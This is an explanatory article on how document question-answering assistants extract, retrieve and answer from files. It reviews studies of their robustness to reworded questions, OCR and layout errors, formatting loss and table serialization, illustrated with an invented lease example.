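# Robustness of document question-answering to rephrased questions, long inputs and adversarial formatting

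## How a document assistant produces an answer, and what a robustness test compares

A document assistant uses a language model to answer questions from files that a user supplies, such as contracts, company reports or scanned letters. Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct after changes that shouldn't matter, such as changes to the wording of the question, the amount of other text in the file or the layout of the page. Researchers measure it by asking for the same fact under two conditions and comparing the results.

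In this invented example, a user uploads a 40-page PDF of a lease and asks, "What notice must the tenant give?" Clause 14.2 requires the tenant to give the landlord two months' written notice before leaving, and clause 15.1 requires three months' notice from the landlord. Clause 14.2 is the evidence, the part of the document from which the correct answer follows. "Two months' written notice" is the gold answer, the answer a test counts as correct.

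### From the file to the answer

Software first turns the PDF into text or images that the model can take in, a step known as extraction, so the model does not receive the file as it looks on the screen. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes a system that converts each page into an image and supplies the page's text beside it. In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, the model receives pictures in a PDF attached to a prompt but not pictures in a Word file, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. If the landlord had pasted a photograph of clause 14 into a Word version of the lease, the assistant would answer without having seen that clause. The tenant would have no easy way to notice, since users do not ordinarily see the extracted text, as Liu and Ming point out in *What Users See Is Not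 What Models Read* (2026).

Next, many assistants cut the text into passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. At 500 tokens a page, the lease comes to 20,000 tokens, or about 50 such passages. A cut can separate a sentence from the words that explain it. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a post from 2024, gives the example of a passage that reports revenue growth of 3% without naming the company or the quarter. Clause 14.2 could have the same problem if it reads "such notice shall be not less than two months" and the word "tenant" appears only in a heading one page earlier.

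A retriever then selects the passages that best fit the question. BM25, a standard keyword retrieval method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each further repetition of a word, and adjusts for the passage's length. For the lease, "notice" and "tenant" would contribute most of a passage's score and "the" almost none. If the lease uses "Lessee" throughout, "tenant" adds nothing to any passage's score.

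Embedding retrieval compares meanings instead. A model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing scores 0% on shared words and 65% on embedding similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on shared words and 28% on embedding similarity. Embedding retrieval is weaker at matching exact strings. In Anthropic's example, an embedding retriever given the query "Error code TS-999" may return text about error codes in general, whereas BM25 looks for that exact code. A question about "clause 14.2" also depends on matching an exact string.

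Combining embeddings with BM25 helps retrieve relevant passages. In Anthropic's own tests, embeddings alone left 5.7% of the relevant passages out of the first 20 results. The rate fell to 2.9% when the company added a short explanation to each passage and combined embeddings with BM25, and to 1.9% when another model also reordered the candidate passages. The rate of wrong answers may be higher or lower than the rate of missing passages.

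The assistant then combines the instructions, question and document text into one sequence. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an interface that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, gives a default of up to 20 passages, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for its GPT-4 and o-series models. Twenty passages would cover between two fifths and four fifths of the 20,000-token lease, depending on how much they overlap. The retriever would therefore be very unlikely to miss clause 14.2 in the lease, but it could easily miss the clause in a property file of several thousand pages.

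In the last step, generation, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs.

### Three ways of supplying the document

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) treats three setups as versions of the same task. The model either receives the whole text, receives retrieved passages, or searches repeatedly itself.

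The simplest method is to put the whole document into the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Such conversions are rough. OpenAI equates 128,000 tokens with about 200 pages, and Anthropic's PDF guide gives 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text per page. The 40-page lease might therefore take anywhere from 16,000 to 120,000 tokens, still a small part of a million-token window.

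With retrieved passages, the model receives only what the retriever has selected for the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

In repeated searching, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model lists the files in a folder, writes a search command, reads the output, and then updates its answer, stops, or tries another pattern, up to a fixed number of rounds. On the lease, a search for "notice" might return a dozen clauses, and a second search for "tenant" near "notice" would narrow them down.

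On five sets of essays and technical papers, their loop reached on average 91% of the correctness score of ordinary embedding retrieval. On a subset of FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings, both methods did badly, but the loop scored higher, with 30% or 33% (the paper's text and table give different averages) against 24% for retrieval. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, which is old by now. Retrieval supplied only five passages of 300 tokens each, less than a tenth of the text that OpenAI's default allowed, so "retrieval" can refer to very different amounts of evidence. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) also found that keyword search did better than embedding search inside assistants that run searches, on 116 questions that the researchers placed in long conversation histories. The researchers say they are not drawing a general conclusion.

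The best arrangement depends on the material and the model. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, repeated searching beat a single search for nearly all models, and giving the model the whole text easily beat both when the model could handle the length. *FinSAgent* (2026) reports the opposite for company filings. A long-context model given the complete annual report answered 64 of 143 questions fully correctly (44.8%), and its average correctness score was 2.98, against 3.32 for the retrieval system the paper proposes. The researchers had an interest in their own system doing well, and they tried only one long-context model. Even so, a tester cannot assume that a robustness result from one arrangement applies to another.

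Commercial products also switch between arrangements without any action by the user. Claude's projects feature switches from whole text to retrieval when the files approach the size of the context window (Anthropic, *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects*, 2026). Anthropic says the quality of the answers stays the same but gives no figures. ChatGPT Enterprise splits a single long document, putting the first 110,000 tokens in the context window and the rest only in a search index. The model can therefore receive a notice clause on page 30 directly but one on page 300 only through search. OpenAI warns that these details may change, and its guide names older model series.

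### Marking the answer

A test needs a rule for what counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly under that rule. One such rule, exact match, accepts only an answer identical to the gold answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

Other rules give partial credit by counting words. Precision is the share of words in the assistant's answer that also occur in the gold answer. Recall is the share of words in the gold answer that also occur in the assistant's answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a retriever, recall is the share of relevant passages it returns, so Anthropic's figure of 5.7% of relevant passages missed is equivalent to a recall of 94.3%.

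Suppose the assistant answers "two months". Exact match gives it zero. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Now suppose it answers "three months' written notice", which is the landlord's period. Three of the four words match, so this wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.75, higher than the correct one.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, counting an answer as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. Extra words don't matter under that rule, but "two months" would still be counted as wrong. Roig removes one source of dispute by fixing the facts in a database first and generating the documents from them, so the correct answers are known before anyone writes a question.

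### What a robustness test compares

A robustness test is a paired comparison. The tester changes one thing about the question, input or file, keeps the gold answer fixed, and checks whether the assistant's answer is still correct. The changed version is called a variant, and a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right is called a flip. Two of the scores in *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) work this way, one varying the question while keeping the correct passage and the other varying the passage while keeping the question.

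One of their changes, deleting the sentence that holds the answer, would not qualify as a variant here. After that deletion, they expect the model either to answer from its training or to report that the information is missing. No model has learned this tenant's notice period in training, so deleting clause 14.2 changes the right response. Any specific period would then be a fabrication, a definite answer to a question that the document does not answer.

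Jang and colleagues used the paired design on 500 questions from each of six datasets, rewriting the questions without changing their meaning. On one dataset, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, a system built on the model QwQ-32B answered 63.4% correctly in the original wording and 50.6% after the researchers inserted spelling errors. That is a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original accuracy. Correct answers fell from 317 to 253, so at least 64 answers changed from right to wrong, and more if some changed from wrong to right.

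A sample of 500 leaves some uncertainty. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 317 correct answers out of 500, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 68%. Some answers also flip when nothing has changed. Roig ran one model with the same settings on two servers of the same type and measured fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63%. A robustness test therefore needs a rerun baseline, the rate at which answers flip when the same input is run again.

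Robustness is a different property from accuracy. If an assistant always picks clause 15.1 and answers "three months" to twenty rewordings of the tenant's question, it is consistent but wrong every time. A consistency score would rate it as perfect, while Zeng and colleagues, who require the answer to be correct, would give it zero. The two properties need not improve together. Jang and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate without being correspondingly more robust. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating answers about natural hazards, paraphrases a question and checks that the answer stays the same, then changes the hazard or the place and checks that the answer changes. On the lease, the second check could use "What notice must the landlord give?" to expose an assistant that answers "two months" to everything.

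Testers also need to separate ordinary variation from adversarial variation. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests five natural kinds of change to the question separately from attacks that plant misleading documents in the collection. A tenant who types "notise" or scans a page badly intends no harm, and the damage depends on how often these errors occur. A landlord might build a PDF that displays "two months" on the page but yields "six months" when the text is extracted. Because he chooses the failure in advance, an average over random typing errors sets no upper limit on the damage he could do.

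### Where each kind of change enters

Rewording a question can change which passages are retrieved. "How long before moving out do I have to tell the landlord?" contains neither "tenant" nor "notice", and a keyword retriever may select clause 15.1 because "landlord" is prominent there. If the whole lease is in the context window, no retriever is needed, and the wording can affect only generation.

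Extra length affects how the assistant selects text and assembles the input. Suppose the letting agent sends the lease bound behind a 300-page building survey. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the survey could fill the 110,000 tokens, and the assistant could then find clause 14.2 only by searching. A larger window would hold the clause, but the input would also contain the whole survey.

Layout changes affect extraction, which happens before the model receives any text. If the lease sets out the tenant's and the landlord's terms in two columns and the software reads straight across them, "two months" and "three months" can end up beside the wrong party. The assistant can then give the wrong notice period even if every later step works correctly.

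## What is lost when ordinary files are converted to text

Parsers, the programs that extract text from files, lose different things from each kind of file, even when nobody has tampered with it. A PDF exported from a word processor usually has a text layer, which holds the characters and their positions on the page. A scanned PDF has only pictures, so software must identify the letters from their shapes, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). A Word file stores the main text in one part and the headers, footnotes and comments in others.

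### Misread, missing and misplaced text

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for parsers, lists 43 kinds of error in running text alone. OCR can turn "rn" into "m", or the zeros in a reference number into the letter O. The first error is usually harmless because the surrounding words make the intended word obvious, but the second prevents a keyword search from finding the reference number.

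A parser can also miss a whole region of the page, or stop early because it has reached its output limit. If clause 14.2 of the lease was in the missing region, an assistant could correctly read the text it received and still wrongly report that the lease has no notice period.

Columns cause a less visible error, because the parser has to infer from the positions of the lines which one comes next. Suppose the lease is in two columns, and clause 15.1 runs from the foot of the left column to the top of the right:

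| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| 14.2 The tenant must give written notice of at least | three months. |
| two months. | 15.2 Notice takes effect on the day |
| 15.1 The landlord must give written notice of at least | the other party receives it. |

A person reads down the left column and then down the right. A parser that goes straight across produces this:

```
14.2 The tenant must give written notice of at least three months.
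two months. 15.2 Notice takes effect on the day
15.1 The landlord must give written notice of at least the other party receives it.
```

The first line is now a fluent sentence with the landlord's figure in the tenant's clause. The other two lines are garbled, but nothing in the first line would prompt a model to doubt it. All 36 words are still there, so a score that counted words but ignored their order would be 100%.

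Word files lose text when a parser reads only the main part of the file and misses the headers, footers and footnotes. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) ran four existing conversion methods on a Microsoft benchmark of 326 questions about 59 Word files, and all four scored zero on the eight questions about footnotes. The researchers, who work at Amazon, were also testing their own parser, which at first scored zero on footnotes, headers and footers. After they added the missing parts, its overall score rose from 0.853 to 0.959, compared with 0.810 for the best of the other methods, so part of its lead comes from repairs they made after seeing the results.

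Losing a header doesn't matter if it held only a page number, but a header can also contain the word "DRAFT" or the date a policy takes effect. Some benchmarks require parsers to leave headers out, an omission that Doulcet and colleagues list as debatable.

Tracked changes, Word's record of edits, can leave the model with the wrong version of a document. Word stores each insertion and deletion inside its own wrapper, which a simple parser skips. Zhao and colleagues examined 28 recorded edits and found that plain-text extraction lost the value altogether in 16 and kept only the old value in 3. If the parties had changed the tenant's notice period from one month to two, the assistant might find no figure in clause 14.2, or it might find "one month" and give that as the answer.

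### Why word-level accuracy understates the damage

Suppose a page of a lease has 500 words, and one clause reads "the tenant may not keep a dog". If the parser drops "not", it still gets 99.8% of the words right, but the assistant tells the tenant that a dog is allowed. A single wrong digit in the rent would lower word accuracy by the same small amount.

Edit distance, a common alternative, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the parser's output into the correct text. Dropping a 150-character clause gives an edit distance of 150, and so do 150 one-letter typos spread across the page. But the missing clause could make a question unanswerable, which the typos are unlikely to do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise edit distance for the same reason in *DOCR-Inspector* and sort parsing errors into 28 types instead.

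Doulcet and colleagues base the penalty for an error on its consequences. Critical errors are those that can mislead a reader, such as a flipped negation, a changed digit or text from two columns run together. Each must lower the page's score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. An error that leaves a visible gap must lower it by at least five points, and a harmless difference, such as extra blank lines, must not lower it at all. The page's final score is S = min(m, c), where m measures how much of the content the parser recovered and c is 100 minus the penalties for the errors detected. With m at 99.8 and penalties of 15 points, the page scores 85.

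In one comparison, a parser added a table of percentages that was not on the page. Its output scored 98.6 on an older metric, the same as another parser's faithful copy. The new scores are 58.7 for the output with the added table and 100 for the faithful copy.

LlamaIndex, the company behind the benchmark, sells the top-ranked parser, which scored 90.1 points against 85.7 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best general-purpose model. The researchers set the severity levels by their own judgement, and they tuned the scoring rules on the same test cases they use to show how well the rules work. They left for future work whether a higher score leads to better answers. The ranking therefore deserves some caution, though none of this affects the arithmetic of the lost "not".

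### Colour and highlighting

A parser can get every word right and still drop information, because writers also use formatting to convey meaning. Zhao and colleagues scanned 6,462 Word files of policies and procedures and found red text or highlighting in 32.8% of them. In 10.3% of the files, it marked a sentence that states an obligation.

They then built a test in which the model had to list every requirement that the document's author had singled out with those marks. The gold answer came from the file, which records the colour and highlighting of each stretch of text, so nobody had to judge what the author meant. A fixed rule scored the answers, without an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct). It counted a requirement as found if four consecutive words from its opening appeared in the answer, ignoring minor words such as "the".

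The main run used Claude Opus 4.6 on 76 documents, three times each, and changed only the parser. F1, precision and recall are calculated over requirements here, rather than over words as in the lease example. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked requirements that the model listed by mistake.

| Parser | F1 | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 0.690 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
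| The same, without labels | 0.605 | 0.811 | 0.010 |
| docx2python | 0.586 | 0.797 | 0.010 |
| docling | 0.150 | 0.196 | 0.043 |
| Plain text | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.005 |

The researchers' parser writes colour and highlighting into the text as tags and adds a label for their meaning, such as "critical warning" for red text. Docx2python, an existing tool, keeps the formatting as HTML and performs fairly close to the researchers' parser. Docling, a widely used converter to Markdown, does far worse. The paper claims that no mainstream converter preserves colour, which is hard to reconcile with docx2python's score of 0.586.

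The task is built to depend on formatting, so these gaps don't apply to ordinary questions. The researchers trained a classifier on the wording alone, and it could tell marked from unmarked requirements only a little better than chance (0.664, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If a tenant asked about a notice period printed in plain black type, a parser that dropped every colour in the file wouldn't affect the answer.

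Zhao and colleagues also say a model that can't see the marks guesses, listing requirements that the author never singled out. This explanation fits docling, whose false-positive rate is about four times that of their own parser, but not plain text, which had the lowest false-positive rate in the table. The F1 and precision for plain text imply a recall of about 4%, so the model was listing hardly anything.

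The researchers removed one kind of formatting at a time, leaving the words unchanged, to find out which kinds mattered. Average F1 per document fell by 0.302 without highlighting and by 0.262 without colour. Removing bold, italics, monospaced type or strikethrough changed it by no more than 0.003. They explain that bold is too common to distinguish particular passages, and one document did have over a thousand bold passages. But the test also counts a requirement as marked only if it is red or highlighted, so bold had little chance to affect the score.

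The researchers pre-registered one further comparison, setting the hypotheses and the analysis before running it. It tested whether labels such as "critical warning" help beyond showing the colour itself. After the first run, they found that their parser was tagging ordinary black text as coloured. They corrected the bug and ran the same design again on 79 documents, with six repeats each.

The labels raised F1 by 0.084 in the first run and 0.085 in the second, but the statistical evidence was weaker in the second. In the first run, the labels did better on 15 documents and worse on two, with 62 ties (p = 0.005). In the second, after the repair, they did better on 13 and worse on four (p = 0.049). The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the labels made no difference, here corrected for testing two hypotheses. If one of those 13 documents had gone the other way, p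 would have been about 0.14, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues report both runs and call the result borderline, which seems right.

They repeated the task with five more models. Plain text failed with all of them, never scoring above 0.075. Across all six models, the researchers' parser convincingly beat docx2python on only four. With Claude Sonnet 5, the parser scored 0.164, slightly below docx2python's 0.180. That model listed only 9% of the marked requirements, although 96% of what it listed was correct.

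### From scanning errors to wrong answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how OCR errors affect retrieval and the final answer. The test used 8,498 questions and 8,561 pages, whose text annotators had corrected by hand. When the best OCR system's output replaced the corrected text, the retriever's score for how much of the evidence it returned fell from 70.0 to 59.2 out of 100. The model's score for its answers when given the right page fell from 43.9 to 37.5, and the complete system's score fell from 36.1 to 31.1.

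The complete system lost five points, or about 14% of its score. Retrieval and generation each lost about 15% when tested separately, so the complete system lost less than the sum of the two. These losses probably overlap, because a question whose evidence is garbled can fail at both steps but produces only one wrong answer.

The complete system scored only 18.7 on questions that required joining text across columns or broken paragraphs, even with the corrected text. It scored 17.8 with text from MinerU, a parser that orders text by rules, but only 8.8 with text from the OCR system that had the best overall result, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). Edit distance was a poor guide here too. MinerU's output was closer to the correct text than that of Marker, another parser, but the retriever found less of the evidence in it (50.1 against 56.6).

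The models answering the questions were small, are now old, and received only two passages per question, so the exact losses may not carry over to current products. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and 570 files chosen to be difficult, with features such as watermarks, multiple columns and very wide pages. On watermarked documents, the OCR score averaged 80.5%, but 90.2% of the answers were correct because the surrounding text filled the gaps. On documents where colour, underlining or strikethrough carries meaning, the OCR score was slightly higher at 82.9%, but only 53% of the answers were correct. The researchers wrote the questions for that group by hand to refer to the styling, so some loss was to be expected.

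In their example, a contract has "ninety (90)" struck out and "sixty (60)" left as the number of days for delivery. OCR copies every character but drops the line through the text, so the result reads "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model could not tell which deadline applied and attributed the conflict to a drafting error. Strikethrough made no difference in Zhao and colleagues' task, but the correct answer here depends on it.

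To see where the losses arose, Sun and colleagues compared one OCR system's output with perfect text. On very wide pages, retrieval recall and answer accuracy both fell by about 22 points, which suggests that most of the damage happened in retrieval. On visually marked text, recall fell by 11 points and accuracy by 41. The retriever usually still found the right passage, but the passage no longer showed which words were coloured or struck out. On multi-column pages, recall fell by 20 points and accuracy by 32. Measuring only the retriever would miss much of the harm on visually marked text and multi-column pages.

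### Page images against extracted text

If extraction loses the appearance of the page, an obvious remedy is to give the model a picture of it. Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, put the same questions to four commercial models from Google and OpenAI with OCR text, with page images and with both. These are the average results when the models received whole documents of up to 50 pages:

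| Input | Correct, company help articles | Correct, public reports and manuals | Cost per 100 questions (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 63.0% | 57.1% | 1.48 |
| Images | 69.8% | 65.6% | 2.78 |
| Both | 72.3% | 64.2% | 3.51 |

Images gave more accurate answers than text, but they cost nearly twice as much and took about twice as long. Images also had an advantage on the help articles, since 93.6% of the questions needed visual evidence such as a screenshot. Adding text to the images did not always improve accuracy. On the public documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.0% with images alone and 62.3% with both.

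On the help articles, GPT-5.4 scored 66.3% with text and 67.9% with images, but it answered 19.7% of the questions correctly in one form and incorrectly in the other. Switching from text to images must therefore have turned roughly 9% of the answers from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. Across all the models and both collections, between 19% and 25% of answers flipped in this way. Some would also have flipped if the same test had simply been rerun. Average accuracy varied by less than one point between reruns, but this doesn't show that few answers flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

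Sun and colleagues got the opposite result. With the same retrieval, GPT-5 answered 73.5% of their questions correctly from text and 52.9% from images of the retrieved pages. Images clearly helped only with the visually marked documents, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.6%. The choice of files may explain part of the disagreement. A long till receipt or a very wide chart is hard to read after the software shrinks it to fit a model's image limit.

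A model can also have trouble finding the evidence in an image it can read. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, 16 page images that almost always included the evidence, and then the same images plus text extracted from those pages. On questions with a single piece of evidence, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.6% with OCR text, and to 69.1% with the PDF's exact text layer.

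The researchers next replaced the extracted text with cropped pictures of the same blocks. The crops contained only what was already in the page images, but they produced 92% of the gain. Drawing red boxes around the blocks on the full pages produced none. The model could therefore read the words but had trouble finding them among 16 dense pages. A model of the same family with four times as many parameters benefited less from the text layer but still gained 23 points.

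The effect of extracted text depended on the kind of evidence. On a separate benchmark, Xia and colleagues found that extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was prose and lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or figure. *Resolving Evidence Sparsity* (2025) likewise reports that page images alone did better on average than images with text, and that text helped mainly where digits or names had to match exactly. In *PILAR* (2026), however, about 74% of the questions classed as visual had their answer somewhere in the OCR text, and on those visual questions text alone did better than page images alone.

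## How the written form of a table changes the answer

A model that receives a document as text gets each table as a single string of characters. Converting a table into this string is called serialization. Software can serialize the same table in several ways, and the choice can change the model's answer even when extraction has preserved every cell.

### One table in three forms

Suppose the lease covers three flats and ends with a schedule of rents and deposits. In Markdown, a light notation for formatting plain text, the schedule looks like this:

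```
| Flat | Rent | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 900 | 1350 |
| 2B | 1100 | 1650 |
| 3C | 950 | 1425 |
```

In HTML, the language of web pages, tags mark each row and cell:

```
<table>
<tr><th>Flat</th><th>Rent</th><th>Deposit</th></tr>
<tr><td>1A</td><td>900</td><td>1350</td></tr>
<tr><td>2B</td><td>1100</td><td>1650</td></tr>
<tr><td>3C</td><td>950</td><td>1425</td></tr>
</table>
```

In row-wise JSON, a format for exchanging data, every value has its own label:

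```
[{"Flat": "1A", "Rent": 900, "Deposit": 1350},
 {"Flat": "2B", "Rent": 1100, "Deposit": 1650},
 {"Flat": "3C", "Rent": 950, "Deposit": 1425}]
```

All three forms keep the cells of a row together, but they differ in how far a value is from its column heading. In Markdown, five other cells stand between "Deposit" and "1650", and the model has to match the third value in the row with the third heading. HTML has the same order with tags added. JSON repeats the heading beside every value. All three forms separate the values in a column. The deposits for 1A and 2B have two cells between them here, and would have 49 in a table with 50 columns.

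JSON can store a table row by row or column by column, as in `{"Deposit": [1350, 1650, 1425]}`, so two studies that both test "JSON" may be testing different layouts.

Some formats cannot represent merged headings. Suppose the schedule has "2025" above one pair of rent and deposit columns and "2026" above another. HTML can record that "2025" covers two columns. Standard Markdown cannot, so a converter may write "2025" followed by an empty cell, and the model has to infer that the year applies to both columns. Row-wise JSON would need the label "Rent" twice in each row, and many programs keep only the second value, which deletes the 2025 rent. Joining the two headings into "2025 Rent" avoids the problem.

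### Relational locality

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) propose that models recover a relation between cells more reliably when the table's written form keeps those cells close together. They call this relational locality.

They tested it by writing the same tables in two ways. One version went row by row, with the headings listed once at the start. The other went column by column, with each heading in front of its values:

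```
Column Flat: 1A | 2B | 3C
Column Rent: 900 | 1100 | 950
Column Deposit: 1350 | 1650 | 1425
```

Every question named a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, such as the deposit for flat 2B. The synthetic tables all had 256 cells, arranged in five shapes ranging from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. For each shape, each model answered questions about both versions of 300 tables. The two versions of a table had the same cells, question and gold answer, so any systematic difference in accuracy came from the written form.

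The hypothesis predicts that extra columns will hurt row-wise text and extra rows will hurt column-wise text. The results for three small models fit that prediction. The figures are column-wise accuracy minus row-wise accuracy, in percentage points:

| Rows × columns | Qwen Coder 3B | Qwen 3B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 4 | −42.3 | −51.7 | −54.0 |
| 16 × 16 | −1.3 | −6.0 | +17.7 |
| 4 × 64 | +39.3 | +35.0 | +59.0 |

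Row-wise text scored far higher than column-wise text on tall tables and far lower on wide ones. Averaging over table shapes could hide this difference. In a second experiment with 16 shapes, the two forms differed by only about two points overall. But at 4 rows and 32 columns, column-wise text scored 58.0% and row-wise text 8.0%, while at 32 rows and 4 columns, row-wise text scored 52.0% and column-wise text 21.3%.

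Every value in a table was unique, so the researchers could trace each wrong answer to the cell it came from. When Qwen Coder was given the widest tables as row-wise text, it picked a cell in the correct row 69.0% of the time but in the correct column only 4.0% of the time. With the tallest tables as column-wise text, it picked the correct column 77.0% of the time and the correct row 7.0%. Guessing would give 25% for the shorter dimension and 1.6% for the longer one. In the lease, picking the wrong column would give the tenant of 2B the flat's rent instead of its deposit, and picking the wrong row would give the deposit for another flat.

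In row-wise text, Qwen Coder's accuracy fell from 49.0% on the tallest tables to 2.7% on the widest. Distance from the heading doesn't explain this drop by itself, because the average number of cells between a value and its heading rose only from 129 to 159. The number of places the model may have to count along a row changed more, from a maximum of 4 to a maximum of 64. The position of the headings also mattered. When the researchers wrote the columns one after another, accuracy across the 16 shapes was 36.4% with each heading in front of its column and 6.0% with all the headings at the start.

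They found a similar effect without a table. They gave Qwen Coder a list of labelled values and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's entries were listed together and 11% when the groups were fully mixed.

The evidence is still narrow. The main experiment used three small models and one kind of lookup, and the list experiment used one model. Ma and colleagues don't identify a mechanism. They also replaced the third model in their original plan and discarded one planned experiment after finding a flaw in its design.

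### Larger models and more varied tables

Xing, He and colleagues (2025) introduced *MMTU*, a benchmark of 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of table task, and found that stronger models were less sensitive to format than earlier studies had reported. They compared Markdown, CSV (values separated by commas), JSON and HTML on GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and two chat models. Format mattered least for GPT-5 and R1, which reason at length before answering, although HTML still lagged behind the other formats. The chat models did better with JSON. The researchers attribute this to values being easier to match to their columns, which fits relational locality.

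Wide tables remained a problem. Accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a large table was 0.81 at 50 rows and 5 columns but 0.43 at 5 rows and 50 columns. On this kind of task, GPT-5 scored 92.0% and GPT-5-Chat scored 54.6%. When o4-mini classified its own errors across the whole benchmark, the largest group, 28%, were mistakes about row or column position.

Xing and colleagues also shuffled the order of rows and columns, which usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, except for questions such as "What is the last payment listed?" Accuracy fell in both cases. It fell more when columns were shuffled, even though the researchers left the three leftmost columns in place to preserve the names that identify each row. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't isolate, is that shuffling separates related columns that often stand side by side, such as a start date and an end date.

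HTML did better in other tests. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared six formats on 1,089 synthetic tables, many with merged cells or several levels of heading. Their own format, an extension of Markdown that can record merged cells, scored 81.3%, HTML 81.2%, ordinary Markdown 81.0% and CSV 80.8%. Only LaTeX, a typesetting language common in scientific papers, was clearly lower, at 77.7%.

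Qwen3-235B accounts for about 84% of the gap between LaTeX and the new format, based on the paper's counts of disagreements between the two. The gap averages only 0.7 points across the other four models, and it was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro. LaTeX had ranked last, but it came second on 515 real tables from another benchmark.

Markdown cannot record merged cells, but this also made little difference to its score. On the first set of synthetic tables to include merged cells, it scored 78.7%, against 79.1% for the new format. Both formats scored about 85% on plain tables with a single row of headings, but the merged tables were also larger, so merging may not explain the whole drop. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models had already answered it correctly, which probably removed some of the questions where the format would have mattered most.

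Table size may explain part of the disagreement about HTML. Kim and colleagues' tables averaged 217 tokens in Markdown and 392 in HTML, while half of the hidden-fact questions in MMTU were longer than about 22,700 tokens. Extra tags may do little harm in a short table but more in an input that is already long.

The best format also depends on the model. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, HTML was best for most models, but the Llama models did best with Markdown, which used 42% fewer tokens. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested 11 assistants that search a large collection of documents, and HTML gave more correct answers for seven of them. The differences were generally modest, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

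Both papers suggest that training data may be responsible. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that a table system trained on one format lost accuracy when only the test format changed, and that most of the loss disappeared when the system was also trained on the new format. Familiarity with a format is therefore a second explanation for format effects, alongside relational locality. A company using a commercial model usually can't see what formats it was trained on, so it has to compare formats on its own documents.

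### Finding the right table

Format can also affect which table the retriever finds. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (Bhandari, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four retrievers on three sets of questions, with the tables written in 17 formats. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the embedding model MPNet ranked the correct table first 9% of the time with HTML and 25% with tab-separated text. BGE-M3, another embedding model, ranged from 22.0% to 31.5% on the same questions.

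The researchers found that heavily marked-up formats such as HTML shift MPNet's embedding of every table in a similar direction, whatever the table contains. A question has no markup, so this shift can change which table's embedding is closest to the question's.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*. Their benchmark has 209 questions and 637 tables. Each correct table belongs to a family of near-identical tables, and the others in the family don't contain the answer. In the lease example, the others might be the rent schedules for other years. The best embedding retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of the questions, but it ranked the correct table first for only 18.2%, about what random choice within the family would give.

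One study describes retrieval as broadly stable across six written forms of a table. With one retriever, the correct table ranked first for between 18.6% and 25.7% of questions, depending on the form. That range isn't much narrower than BGE-M3's, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The subset used for this comparison has at most 98 questions, so the seven-point gap amounts to seven questions at most.

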